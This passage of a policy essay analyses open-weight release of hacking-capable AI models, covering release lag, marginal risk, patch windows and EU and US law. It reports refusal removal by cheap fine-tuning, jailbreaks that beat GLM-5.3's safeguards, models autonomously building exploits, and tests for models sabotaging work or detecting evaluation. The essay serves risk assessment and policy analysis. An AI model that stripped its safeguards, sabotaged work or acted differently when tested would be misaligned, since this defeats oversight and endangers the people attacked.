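| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, combined index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | about 5 months |
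| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days |

When its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind closed models in general ability but about five months behind in hacking. In this case, a forecast based on general benchmarks would have underestimated how long defenders had to prepare. The lag also depends on when it is measured. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro, so its lag on Raschka's measure had grown from 64 days to 93. All these figures count from a closed model's release, and its developer may have had the same ability in private for some time before that.

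Z.ai's two-week delay added only about a tenth to the time defenders already had from the lag of 4 to 7 months. But the lag helps only defenders who can use the closed models. A small software project without access to Mythos may not get a capable security agent until somebody publishes the weights, so a longer delay would also postpone that help.

### What monitored use leaves out

A period of monitored access is a poor guide to misuse after release, because the people and the model will both be different. Someone planning a crime has good reason to stay off a service that keeps logs and to wait for the download. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that people would seriously misuse its model once it was open. It offers monitored access for a month and sees no serious misuse. If the model is safe, this was bound to happen. If it is dangerous, a quiet month was still 90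 percent likely, because most of those who would misuse it are waiting. The probability that the model is dangerous is now

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18 percent.

The developer has therefore learned very little about this risk from the month of monitoring. It would have learned much more if the misusers were careless, as many are. The absence of a wave of attempted fraud during the trial is only weak reassurance, although the presence of one would be a clear warning.

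Monitored users also cannot remove the model's safeguards or spend months retraining it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 against prompts designed to get round its refusals. It found that the model may resist them better than other Chinese open-weight models do, but cautioned that people who run their own copy can get past the safeguards regardless of the test results. No one could have learned from records of how customers used GLM-5.2 how much better GLM-5.3 would become, with further training, at building attacks.

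Hosted fine-tuning and vetted access to the weights narrow this gap by letting people try some of the same changes before release. A developer can also make such changes itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Monitoring is more informative when a model has few safeguards to remove. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks, so AISI could measure its ability without modifying it.

### Two weeks is a short time to patch

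Z.ai's ledger lists an average of nine flaws per project. For each one, a maintainer has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and publish a new version, which every user then has to install. An agent can speed up the first few steps, but it cannot make users such as hospitals restart their servers to install the update. Security researchers who report a flaw privately often give the vendor 90 days before they publish, and the vendor usually has far fewer than nine flaws to deal with at once.

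A short delay can still be useful if defenders fix the worst flaws first. Fixing one flaw in the Linux kernel protects many machines, whereas hundreds of minor flaws in little-used programs may hardly matter. Defenders can also prepare without fixing every flaw, for example by disconnecting old equipment from the internet or getting better at detecting intruders. But two weeks is too short for most large organisations to do much of this.

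A longer delay would help defenders only if they used the extra time. People may put off repairs until an attack seems close, and a developer cannot make other organisations hurry. The developer can at least check progress by asking its partners each week how many serious flaws remain unfixed and how many machines still run the old software.

### When a rival releases first

A delay stops being useful once somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Suppose a lab would release its weights in month 5 and a rival will release an equal model in month 6. If the lab waits three months, its own weights come out in month 8, but the public has had the rival's since month 6. The delay has bought one month. For a delay of d months, the time gained is

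min(d, r − t),

where t is the month in which the lab would have released and r is the month in which the rival releases. If the rival has already released, the delay gains nothing. In the example, the lab spends months 7 and 8 losing users to its rival without making anyone safer.

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights, for example, probably gave two full weeks of benefit, because the model was well ahead of other open-weight models at building attacks. If Z.ai had kept the weights private until the following February, the benefit would probably have ended on 4 November, about ten weeks after the actual release, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. This estimate assumes that K3.1 Pro is at least as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, which seems likely because K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, while GLM-5.3 was far behind Mythos 5 at building attacks in Z.ai's tests. It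 also assumes that Moonshot would have released its model on the same date, although it might have hurried to take the lead or followed Z.ai's example and waited.

Closed models can catch up even sooner. GPT-5.5 came out the same month as Mythos Preview and did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that sceptics have argued from this that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 through hosted access and could still watch for misuse, so the launch did not have the same effect as publishing equally capable weights.

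Özcan and colleagues describe a similar mismatch from 2025. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to people making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's updated R1 scored higher on combined general benchmarks and was free to download. Özcan and colleagues accept that those benchmarks differ from Anthropic's own risk tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous despite its higher scores. They object more broadly that one company can publish the kind of model that another holds back as unsafe, and do so with little testing.

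If both labs in the example agreed to wait three months, the first public release would move from month 5 to month 8, and defenders would gain the full three months. But each lab would have to trust the other, and a third lab outside the agreement could still release in month 6. A common standard of the kind Özcan and colleagues want would have to cover every developer near the frontier.

### Evidence for moving to the next stage

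Thinking Machines does not answer the hardest questions about staged release: what evidence should justify the next stage, how much uncertainty is acceptable, what should pause the process, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes conditions for stopping.

The more control a developer is about to give up, the more evidence of safety it should need. If it opens hosted access to a thousand more companies and some of them misuse the model, it can close their accounts the next day, so modest testing may be enough. Publishing the weights calls for much stronger evidence, including tests of versions deliberately made more dangerous. Logs from the earlier stages cannot replace those tests.

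The developer of an agent that is good at hacking could also set a target for repairs, such as having fixes available for 90 percent of the critical flaws its partners have found. The right figure is debatable, but setting one in advance would make it harder to declare success just because the launch date had arrived. Z.ai tied its release to completing its assessments and strengthening its safeguards, but did not announce what result would have made it wait longer. The target would also need an exception for when a rival has made an equally capable model public, since the developer would then gain little by waiting for the last repairs.

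Outside testers can work quickly enough to inform a decision about releasing a model's weights. Moonshot began offering hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, four days before the weights came out, the British and American governments' testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. K3 completed a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best models did so in 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as it had planned before the tests.

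## Measuring the risk a release adds

The British and American testers placed Kimi K3 well behind the best closed American models but found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. Moonshot could have argued that K3 added nothing new because stronger models already existed. A critic could have replied that criminals had no copies of those models and would soon have a copy of K3. Both would have been using the same test results but making different assumptions about the world without the release.

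### Harm with the release and without it

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two forecasts:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose the expected cost of fraud in a country next year is $100 million if a certain model stays private and $104 million if its developer publishes it. The release then adds $4 million of expected harm, even if fraudsters use the published model in crimes worth $30 million, because they would have committed most of those crimes anyway with other tools.

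Marginal risk can also be negative, because the attacks that defenders use the model to prevent may outweigh the attacks it makes possible. A forecast of harm with the release has to account for both. Marginal risk does not include benefits unrelated to safety, such as cheaper software, so a developer has to weigh those separately.

Two publications from 2024 brought this approach into the debate on open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much open models add to what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. An assessor using their framework names a specific threat, then works out how serious it is and how good the defences are without open models, before looking for evidence of what open models add. The assessor also considers how easily people could defend against the added risk,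 and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. A few months later, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and that the government should keep watching for evidence that would.

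Nobody can measure expected harm directly, so assessors test what a model can do and compare its scores with those of other models. They then have to guess whether criminals would use the model, whether its attacks would work outside a test, and how much damage a successful attack would cause.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's account of its Inkling release is a clear example of a developer using marginal risk to decide whether to publish. Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small were not among the world's most capable models, so the lab mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether they might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to access, because they accept images and sound as well as text and are easy to customise.

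The company's own tests covered three areas. The first was hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the tests measured what the models knew and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second was broader misuse, including harmful requests to an agent with tools. The third set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. A model that refused everything would do badly on these pairs, so they test whether a model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In all three areas, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

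Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI tested how the models treated vulnerable users, such as people with eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that a model might escape its operators' control, for example by sabotaging work or detecting that it was in a test. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open-weight models allow, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

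Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

This is a reasonable argument for a model in the middle of the field, and including fine-tuned versions makes it much stronger than a report on refusals alone. But the company's post gives no scores and does not name the comparison models, so readers cannot tell whether "comparable" means slightly worse or slightly better. Small differences matter a great deal here because the next developer may include Inkling in its own comparison. Thinking Machines expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

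### A baseline that rises with every release

Suppose ten developers each release a model, one after another, and each release raises the risk by 3 percent of the level the previous one left. The total after ten releases is

1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

times the original risk, an increase of 34 percent. All ten developers could truthfully report that their model added only 3 percent, and an assessor who looked at each release separately might approve every one. After 24 such releases the risk would have doubled.

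A developer can reply that it should not have to answer for the whole increase. If the tenth developer in the example keeps its weights private, the other nine models remain in circulation and the risk is still about 30 percent above the original level, instead of 34. The tenth developer may also be a university group with a modest model. Holding the group responsible for what others published seems unfair and not very useful.

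This reply is right about what one developer can change, but a government writing a rule for all ten affects the whole 34 percent. So there may be no single correct baseline. The developer needs to know what its own release would add to the models already available, while someone setting a common standard needs to know the combined risk added by all the releases the standard would permit.

Comparing each release with existing models can miss added risk when two labs publish equally capable models at about the same time. Suppose the risk is 100 units if neither publishes and 110 if one or both do. Each lab can correctly say that its own release added nothing, because the other lab's model was available anyway. The two marginal risks then add up to zero, even though the risk has risen by 10 units. Splitting the 10 units equally seems a fair way to share responsibility, since either lab might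 have gone first, but it does not determine whether either lab should publish.

Scores on ExploitBench, a public test, show how fast the baseline moved in the summer of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that a model gets a version of Chrome's V8 engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test has 41 flaws and 16 levels of success, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. The score is the share of these levels the model reaches across all the flaws.

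| Open-weight model | Weights published | ExploitBench score | Gain over the previous row | Gain since GLM-5.2 | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24% | – | – | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | 8 points | 8 points | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54% | 22 points | 30 points | Z.ai |

An assessor who compared GLM-5.3 only with K3 would have missed a quarter of the rise since June. That matters little over two months but would matter much more over two years of monthly releases. Assessors can guard against this by publishing two comparisons, one with the best open-weight model at the time and one with the best at a fixed earlier date. The scores are only a rough guide to risk, since nobody knows how much extra harm a point on ExploitBench represents.

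### Choosing between open and closed rivals

CAISI compares Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, and its methods affect what the comparison can show about marginal risk. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it controlled. It tested the American models without their providers' filters to measure their full ability. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. It solved 39 percent of a set of difficult security puzzles like those used in hacking contests, while Mythos Preview solved 66 percent and GPT-5.5 solved about 70 percent.

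These results show which model is more able, but most people cannot use an American model with its filters off. A criminal can choose between a filtered closed model and an open-weight model on a private machine. If the filters work well, the closed model gives that criminal little help, so a new open-weight model may add a lot of risk even though it is months behind, but it adds less if the filters are easy to get round. The baseline therefore depends on how well closed models resist misuse, which is harder to measure than their ability to solve puzzles.

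GLM-5.2's refusals were inconsistent. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, but it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks. Building an attack looks like ordinary security research unless someone states a criminal purpose. Kimi K3 behaved similarly, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone had already gained initial access and directed it to attack. In a 32-step simulated attack used to test both models, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, six steps fewer than K3.

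The two institutes were less certain about K3's overall hacking ability than about that of other models, because they had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone. A model can be good at attacking a browser engine but poor at moving through a company's network, so a single benchmark may be misleading about its marginal risk.

### What GLM-5.3 added

GLM-5.3 is the hardest case so far for the view that each open release adds only a little risk. CAISI assessed it on 17 September 2026 and judged it the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026) reports that CAISI put the model about four months behind the American frontier. This gap is smaller than the six to seven months Barry measured, but CAISI and Barry used different tests.

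Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) also reports these counts.

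Anthropic also gave the models 100 tasks based on flaws in open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The change from no successes to a few percent is significant because an attacker can run an agent hundreds of times and needs only one attempt to succeed.

In another test, an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. This is the most worrying of the results because nobody had told the model where to look. However, the researcher was an expert, and a novice might have achieved less with the model.

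Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most simulated requests but failed against Claude models that had their safeguards in place. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and strong safeguards are one of its main selling points.

The findings on ability depend less on trusting Anthropic, because other testers found much the same. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was close to the 57 percent CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, an AI security firm, tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best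 result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

How much risk the release added depends heavily on the baseline. GLM-5.3 could do almost nothing that Mythos Preview couldn't, but it was a large step up from Kimi K3, the best model anyone could download at the time. The comparison with K3 is more relevant, because criminals presumably had no access to Mythos Preview. But since late August, any developer whose model hacks no better than GLM-5.3 has been able to report truthfully that comparable models are already available.

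### Few recorded attacks

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert argued that the release had changed little. He accepted that GLM-5.3 had crossed the ability threshold people associated with Mythos, but nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model, the world would probably have been more or less fine, with more incidents as existing trends accelerated but no sudden jump. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, though Lambert admits he has much to learn about how the security world works and thinks the true answer will take years to emerge.

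Lambert partly agrees with his opponents. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had warned in August that models like this would accelerate threats, and Lambert also expects some acceleration. They disagree mainly about how much and how soon.

The evidence from missing reports depends on how often investigators can trace an attack to a model. Suppose the release had led to ten serious attacks by early October, and investigators had an independent probability q of publicly tracing each one to GLM-5.3. The chance of no attribution at all is

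(1 − q)¹⁰.

If each attack independently has a 50 percent chance (q) of being reported, the chance that ten attacks all go unreported is about 0.1 percent, so the lack of reports practically rules out ten attacks. If q is 5 percent, that chance is 60 percent. Someone who had thought ten attacks and no attacks equally likely would then still see a 37 percent chance that there were ten.

For an open-weight model on a private machine, q is probably low. Investigators usually can't tell from stolen data or malicious code which model an attacker used, and victims may take months to notice a break-in. A closed provider can search its own logs, which is how Anthropic was able to publish accounts of criminals and spies using Claude. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two of these accounts, including one of what Anthropic called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign.

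This difference in visibility also weakens another of Lambert's points, that public information links closed models, not open ones, to most known attacks involving AI. That may be because attackers prefer closed models, which have usually been better and easier to use. But closed models would dominate the public record even if attackers used both kinds equally, because closed providers can see misuse and report it.

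If GLM-5.3 had let thousands of amateurs shut down hospitals and banks in September, the disruption would have been obvious even if nobody had traced it to the model. The absence of such a wave is good evidence against the most alarming short-term predictions. It is much weaker evidence against a gradual increase, which could be hard to detect among the many attacks that happen anyway.

A quiet month is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a release created a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through the first six weeks without one would be 99.8 percent. Attackers, like companies, also need time to learn a new tool. A better test of Lambert's view would track the number of break-ins, the time between when a flaw is announced and when attackers first use it, and victims' losses over a year or more. Even then, it would be difficult to separate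 the effect of one model from everything else that changed.

### Does wide access help attackers or defenders?

Advocates of open models often argue that wide access makes everyone safer. For hacking, this argument depends on several claims: that some defenders cannot get what they need from closed models, that open models help them find flaws, that people repair those flaws before attackers use them, and that attackers gain less than defenders do.

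In July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents after hosted models refused to do so. This case is the best evidence that some defenders need an open model. The agents had got into some of the company's datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face did not have to send such sensitive records to an outside company because it ran the model on its own infrastructure. Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of open models, describes the case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) and concludes that open models make defence easier. He compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on how people use it than on how its maker built it.

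The incident is weaker evidence for releasing ever more capable hacking models. Hugging Face needed the model to understand an attack that had already happened, and reading logs takes much less skill than breaking into a browser. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this in July, so the same need would not have justified releasing GLM-5.3 in August. Closed providers could also solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, though that would not help a company that refuses to send its logs outside its own systems.

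Capable models almost certainly help defenders find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and they also accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. Defenders who own the code have an advantage because they can give an agent the full source, design documents and test systems. If the software is open source, an attacker can read the same code and may find the same flaws.

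Repairs pose more problems for the argument, because users can be slow to install a fix and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench gives a model both the faulty program and the patch, which is what an attacker has on the day a patch comes out. In one case, according to Blanco, Anthropic spent only $20.40 to have GLM-5.3 build an attack on a publicly known flaw.

Suppose the average user installs a fix 60 days after it is published, and skilled attackers need 30 days to work out an attack from it. The user is then exposed for 30 days. If an agent cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 59 days, and the user would have to install the fix within 31 days to bring it back to 30. An agent that helps the software's maker write the fix faster does not change these figures, because both periods are counted from the day the fix is published.

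Chmura (2026) predicted this problem in April in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, forecasting more attacks on known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months. The danger is greatest for organisations that install updates slowly or have equipment nobody can update, such as old hospital scanners. In the long run, developers could use the same agents to find most flaws before they ship a program, leaving attackers fewer patches to learn from. That would favour defenders, but it would not protect software already in use.

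The last claim, that attackers gain less from openness than defenders do, is the most doubtful. A bank or a government agency can usually buy access to a closed model, and the larger ones may qualify for a version with fewer restrictions. Providers are less likely to tolerate a criminal gang as a customer. An open release therefore gives the gang a model it could not easily buy, while the bank may already have a better one. The defenders who gain most are those shut out of closed models by their location, the price or the filters.

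Saxe argues that no single task holds most criminals back, but an agent could speed up nearly all of their tasks, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, while a human checks in occasionally. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) adds that GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as its closed rivals. A lower price helps defenders too, but it matters most to attackers who want to try the same attack on thousands of victims and can accept a low success rate.

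However, an attack usually has many steps, and defenders need to catch only one of them. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 succeeded in simulated networks, but they would probably do worse against a company that watches its network closely. Many small companies don't keep such a close watch, and they are also the least likely to run their own AI agent to look for flaws. Even if wide access helped defenders on average, most of the benefits could go to organisations with good security teams and most of the losses to those without.

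On present evidence, a big jump in openly available hacking ability probably favours attackers at first, because they can use a new model the day it appears, while defenders have to wait for millions of people to install updates. How long this advantage lasts depends on how quickly organisations change their habits. Lawfare assumes that everyone will eventually have a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into tightening security, since keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". Better security would be worthwhile in any case, but delaying criminals' access may still be useful.

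### Why biology may be different

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, with biology as his main example. He worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the accelerated US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, which still had to run trials, build up production and reach hundreds of millions of people.

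Biology has no equivalent of a software update. An operating system maker can send a fix to every connected computer in a day, even if some owners delay installing it. A new virus would keep spreading while people developed, manufactured and administered a vaccine. A model that helped equally with designing a virus and a vaccine could therefore still favour the attacker. The chance of such an attack may be tiny, but the harm could be large enough to dominate the calculation of marginal risk.

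Amodei's argument is weakest where it assumes that a model would remove the main obstacle to a biological attack. Growing and handling a dangerous virus takes laboratory skill, equipment and patience, and an agent that answers questions correctly may not supply enough of these. Better detection, masks and air filtering could also slow an outbreak before a vaccine was ready. Amodei claims only that attackers are at least as likely as defenders to have the advantage, and he wants to settle the question by testing models before release.

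Tests for biological risk are less developed than the ones for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but its benchmark did not check whether the answers were correct, and a confident wrong answer could waste an attacker's time. Testers can run a hacking agent against a copy of a real program and see whether the attack works, but nobody can safely or legally do the same with a pandemic virus. Testers have to use harmless substitutes, such as written questions or laboratory tasks with safe organisms, and then judge how far the results apply to a real attack.

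## Legal duties and the limits of government control

An estimate of marginal risk can help a developer decide whether to publish a model, but it does not determine who should be responsible for any harm that follows. With closed deployment, one company usually trains the model, hosts it and can switch it off. An open-weight release divides these roles among parties who may not know of one another.

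### Four parties and one break-in

Suppose a lab trains an agent and publishes the weights. A hobbyist removes the refusals and uploads the new version. A hosting company puts that version on its servers. One of the company's customers uses it to break into a clinic's network and lock the patient records, and the clinic loses $2 million.

The customer has committed a crime and is the obvious person to pursue. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the clinic may never find the customer, or the customer may have no money. The clinic's lawyers will then consider claims against the host, the hobbyist and the lab.

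dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, offers a way to divide the blame, which is that each party answers for the choices it controlled. The lab controlled the training, the testing and the decision to release. A download site controls what it displays about a file's origin and which security checks it runs. Whoever builds an agent into a product decides what data and tools it can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what to log. Users answer for deliberate misuse. Several parties can share responsibility for one incident.

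This works well for ordinary accidents. If a company lets an agent delete pages from its website without approval and keeps no backup, the company could have prevented the loss by changing a setting, while the lab did not know the website existed.

If responsibility in the clinic case depended only on who had control on the day of the break-in, the principle would have the strange result that a developer could shed responsibility by giving up control. The lab gave up its controls when it published the weights, whereas a closed provider would have kept its controls and would have to answer for using them badly.

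The developer still had control when it decided whether to release the model. Similarly, someone who hands car keys to a drunk friend cannot steer the car afterwards but did control the keys. The dri.es essay makes a similar point about models that could help cause a catastrophe, which may be beyond anyone's real control once published. The developer's whole responsibility then rests on the decision to release and on what it knew or could have found out at the time. Tests of deliberately modified versions therefore matter legally as well as technically.

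American law has no special rule for model weights, so the clinic would probably sue the lab for negligence. It would have to show that the lab failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused its loss. A criminal's deliberate act often breaks the causal link between a party's carelessness and a victim's loss, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. People have removed the refusals from so many open-weight models that the lab would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the hobbyist's work.

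The lab could still argue that its release made no difference because the customer would otherwise have used another model. American courts have generally rejected a similar argument in cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They have held both fire-setters liable, since otherwise each could escape liability by blaming the other. The comparison is imperfect because only one model was used in the break-in, and it is uncertain how a court would rule.

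The claims against the host and the hobbyist depend heavily on what each of them knew. The host could see its customer's traffic, so ignoring an obvious attack would count against it. Removing a model's refusals is not generally a crime in itself, but in Britain it is an offence to supply a tool intending someone to use it for hacking. The hobbyist's description of the file could therefore matter more, as evidence of intent, than the change to the weights.

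The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive gives consumers a stronger claim over defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for injuries, damaged property and certain lost data caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was careful. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for the software's defects. It is unclear whether free weights count as non-commercial when their developer also sells hosted access to the same model. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market can also count as its manufacturer. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a clinic could not use it to recover its own losses.

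### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act works mainly by imposing duties before any harm occurs. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Those rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, do not apply yet.

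The EU AI Act's rules cover anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. The Commission counts publishing a model on a download site as putting it on the market, so Moonshot and Z.ai have duties under the Act even if they have no office in Europe.

Open-source models get a partial exemption, which they lose if they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

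| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give technical information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
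| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

A model qualifies as open source only if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission interpreted this to exclude licences that allow only research or require a separate deal above a certain number of users. Under that reading, the MIT License on *GLM-5.3* qualifies, but the licence on *Kimi K3* probably does not, because it requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot.

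A model counts as posing systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models. A common estimate puts the number of training operations at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would cross the line after about 16 trillion tokens. Several developers of open-weight models have reported using more than that, so K3 has very likely crossed it. Qwen4-35B-A3B, with 3 billion active parameters, would need around 560 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use. In practice the exemption helps small models, while the largest open-weight agents have to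 meet the same duties as their closed rivals.

Some of those duties are hard to carry out after release. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this is hardly possible once the weights are public. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code takes account of how hard it is to monitor open-weight models and emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. The French developer Mistral reportedly committed to it.

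### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, with duties of their own. Under the 2025 guidelines, this applies only to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

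Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The line is then

(3 × 10²⁵) / 3 = 10²⁵.

A company that uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for further training becomes a provider and takes on the duties for systemic risk. A hobbyist who uses 10²⁰ operations to remove the refusals is below the threshold by a factor of 100,000. On one data-centre chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that job would take about 70 hours and cost perhaps $200 in rent. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models needed about 10¹⁹ operations by the same formula.

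Larger attacks also fall far short of the threshold. The US House Homeland Security Committee estimated in a November 2026 report that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. At $2.50 an hour for the same chip, $3,000 buys about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, and the threshold is nearly 6,000 times higher.

The one-third test measures how much computing a modifier used, which indicates fairly well how much new ability they added but very poorly how much protection they removed. The legal question is whether the change was significant, and the amount of computing is only an indication, so the Commission could argue that a fine-tune that used little computing significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But developers and hobbyists will base their plans on the one-third threshold.

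A lower threshold would cover more people than the Commission could supervise, including anyone who adapts a model for a task such as sorting complaints. Hugging Face holds millions of models, most of them harmless derivatives. A duty to write documentation would also not stop an anonymous uploader. The Act leaves most of the burden on the original developer, who has to consider before release what others could do to the model. This matches the idea that responsibility should rest on the last party with meaningful control.

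The guidelines also cover a developer that tries to avoid the Act by excluding Europe from its licence. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company counts as the model's provider. A small European start-up could therefore have a provider's duties for a model it did not help train.

### American federal rules

The United States has no general law on publishing weights. President Biden's 2023 order required the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process instead. Government agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days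 before they share a covered model with other trusted partners. Under the Federal Register text, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or publishing a model, though Congress could still create one.

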